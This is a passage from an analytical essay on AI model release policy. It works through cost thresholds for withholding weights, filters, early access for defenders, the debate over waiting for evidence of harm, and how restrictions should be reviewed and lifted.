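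For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to propose a numerical limit. A regulator would therefore have to base access rules on how strong the evidence is and a rough idea of the possible loss.

### Once the weights are public

A developer can tighten a filter on its own service within days, but it cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies. A short delay is therefore more valuable before publishing the weights than before offering the model only through the developer's own service.

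Suppose p is 30% and the other figures are as in the first example. Permanently withholding the weights fails the test because p is below 40%. Publishing them immediately carries an expected preventable loss of $1.5 billion (30% of $5 billion). Now suppose a trial could settle whether the hazard is real, and waiting for it would cost $200 million. The developer would then withhold the weights only if the trial confirmed the hazard, which has a 30% chance, so the expected cost is $800 million ($200 million + 0.3 × $2 billion). A temporary restriction is therefore worthwhile here, although a permanent one is not. Real trials leave some doubt, so the actual saving would be smaller.

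Restricting one model achieves less, and r in the formula is lower, if attackers can download another that is nearly as good. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for the filter would rise from 1% to 5%, and withholding the model would never be worthwhile. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. But not everyone can use a model as soon as it is available. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

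Commey mainly argues that a restriction may delay defenders more than it delays the most dangerous attackers. A state or a large criminal group can steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at an average rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. At a rate of λ, the probability of still lacking a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so after one year it would be 39% for an attacker and 50% for a defender.

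These rates are illustrative, and even if they were right, they would not make release the better choice, because a restriction can still stop unskilled attackers who would never find a substitute. Those attackers gain the most from a public model. Commey compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy is best under some of them. Controlled access is best in 18% of all combinations, but in 38% of the quarter with the most opportunistic misuse. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

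A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This creates a head start only if they finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the early access lasts t years, Commey gives the probability as:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

With Commey's main assumptions, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers only three months (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that rate. A developer should therefore judge a head start by how many systems the defenders have fixed rather than by how long it has lasted.

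A government can stop companies in its own country from offering a model, but it cannot delete copies abroad. Once a dangerous model is widely available, it may be better to invest in measures that protect against every model, such as repairing vulnerable software or screening DNA orders. These measures reduce L without requiring control over the weights.

### Should governments wait for evidence of harm?

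The cost formula does not settle how a government should act while p and L are still largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues, who named the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, do not recommend a policy, but they warn that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. The dilemma is real for laws, because they are hard to repeal. It is arguably less severe for the many measures that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as a filter that a developer can remove after a month if it works badly.

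Several critics of early action want evidence of the harm itself. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he called for policy based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues reply that a lack of past disasters can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. The critics' best answer is that the same argument applies to any technology, including safe ones. But requiring evidence of the harm itself would give too little weight to tests that find a specific dangerous ability.

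Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is the right quantity to measure, since L should include only the extra loss. But measuring it takes human trials, which have been slower than the release of new models. If nobody has to run the trials, governments may never get the evidence Casado asks for.

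The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. This is a serious objection to the lower rows of the table above, where an invented probability can look like a measurement. But a government still has to choose, and if it declines to withhold the model in the first example, it is acting as if p were below 40%, whether or not it writes down a number. The objection applies less to hacking, which has a record of real attacks.

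Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take a more moderate position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. In the passage Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and his co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence if governments pursue "highly committal policy". This agrees with the cost formula, in which a more burdensome restriction needs a higher p. The article also proposes research on marginal risk and a plan that matches policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague, and object that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not refute it. A stronger objection is that allowing a release can also be highly committal, because no later policy can take back dangerous weights that a company publishes while the government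 waits for better evidence.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies have a legal incentive not to document dangers, since a court might later use the records against them.

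Critics could answer that the line between the two kinds of rule is not always clear. A process rule that makes a developer wait three months for an outside assessment also delays the release by three months. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what they propose, but this is less reassuring for a small company. A mandatory assessment should therefore require stronger evidence than a registration form.

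Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. By the mid-1960s, many studies of people had linked smoking to lung cancer. No comparable studies exist for AI and biological weapons.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that precaution can distort a regulator's priorities, protect existing companies from competition and hold back innovation. It recommends rules for specific applications instead of general ones. This works well for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, where a regulator can identify the product and its seller, but a terrorist using a general model won't register that use. The regulator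 could still write specific rules for companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment, which would reduce the need to restrict the model.

### Reviewing and lifting restrictions

Any of the four quantities in the formula can change after a restriction begins. New trials change p, and better DNA screening lowers L. A rival's open-weight model lowers r, and a more accurate filter lowers C. If screening cut L in the first example from $10 billion to $1 billion, withholding the model would no longer be worthwhile at any p, and the filter would be worthwhile only if p were above 10%.

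New evidence about the hazard can justify lifting one restriction but not another. Suppose p, the probability that the hazard is real, is 50%, and a large trial then finds no important benefit from the model. If such a result has a 25% chance when the hazard is real and a 90% chance when it is not, p falls to about 22% (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.90)). The developer could then release the model, because withholding it is justified only if p is above 40%, but should keep the filter, which is justified if p is above 1%.

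According to Behrens and Özcan, French nuclear operators must submit regular safety reviews, particularly if they modify a plant, and must periodically renew their licences. For AI, a decision to withhold a model could expire after a few months unless the regulator renewed it with current evidence. A filter that imposes little burden could stay in place until someone showed that it was no longer needed. The burden of proof would then fall on the side whose mistake would do more harm.

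Some events should lead to an early review. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. The last two could justify tightening a restriction. A successful trial of verified access could justify loosening one, even if the model were still dangerous.

A period without attacks may result from the restriction itself, so the developer can learn more by loosening it in stages, first for vetted users, then for the public on a service it monitors. If misuse increases, the developer can return to the previous stage. Publishing the weights has to come last because it is the only stage the developer cannot undo.

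Developers should not make these decisions alone. Commey points out that a company that sells access to a closed model earns money from the restriction whether or not it improves security, while a company that gains customers by publishing weights may ignore the harm to others. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable. Regulators can also be slow or mistaken, so whoever imposes a restriction should publish the model's class, the estimated downsides and the evidence that would justify lifting it.
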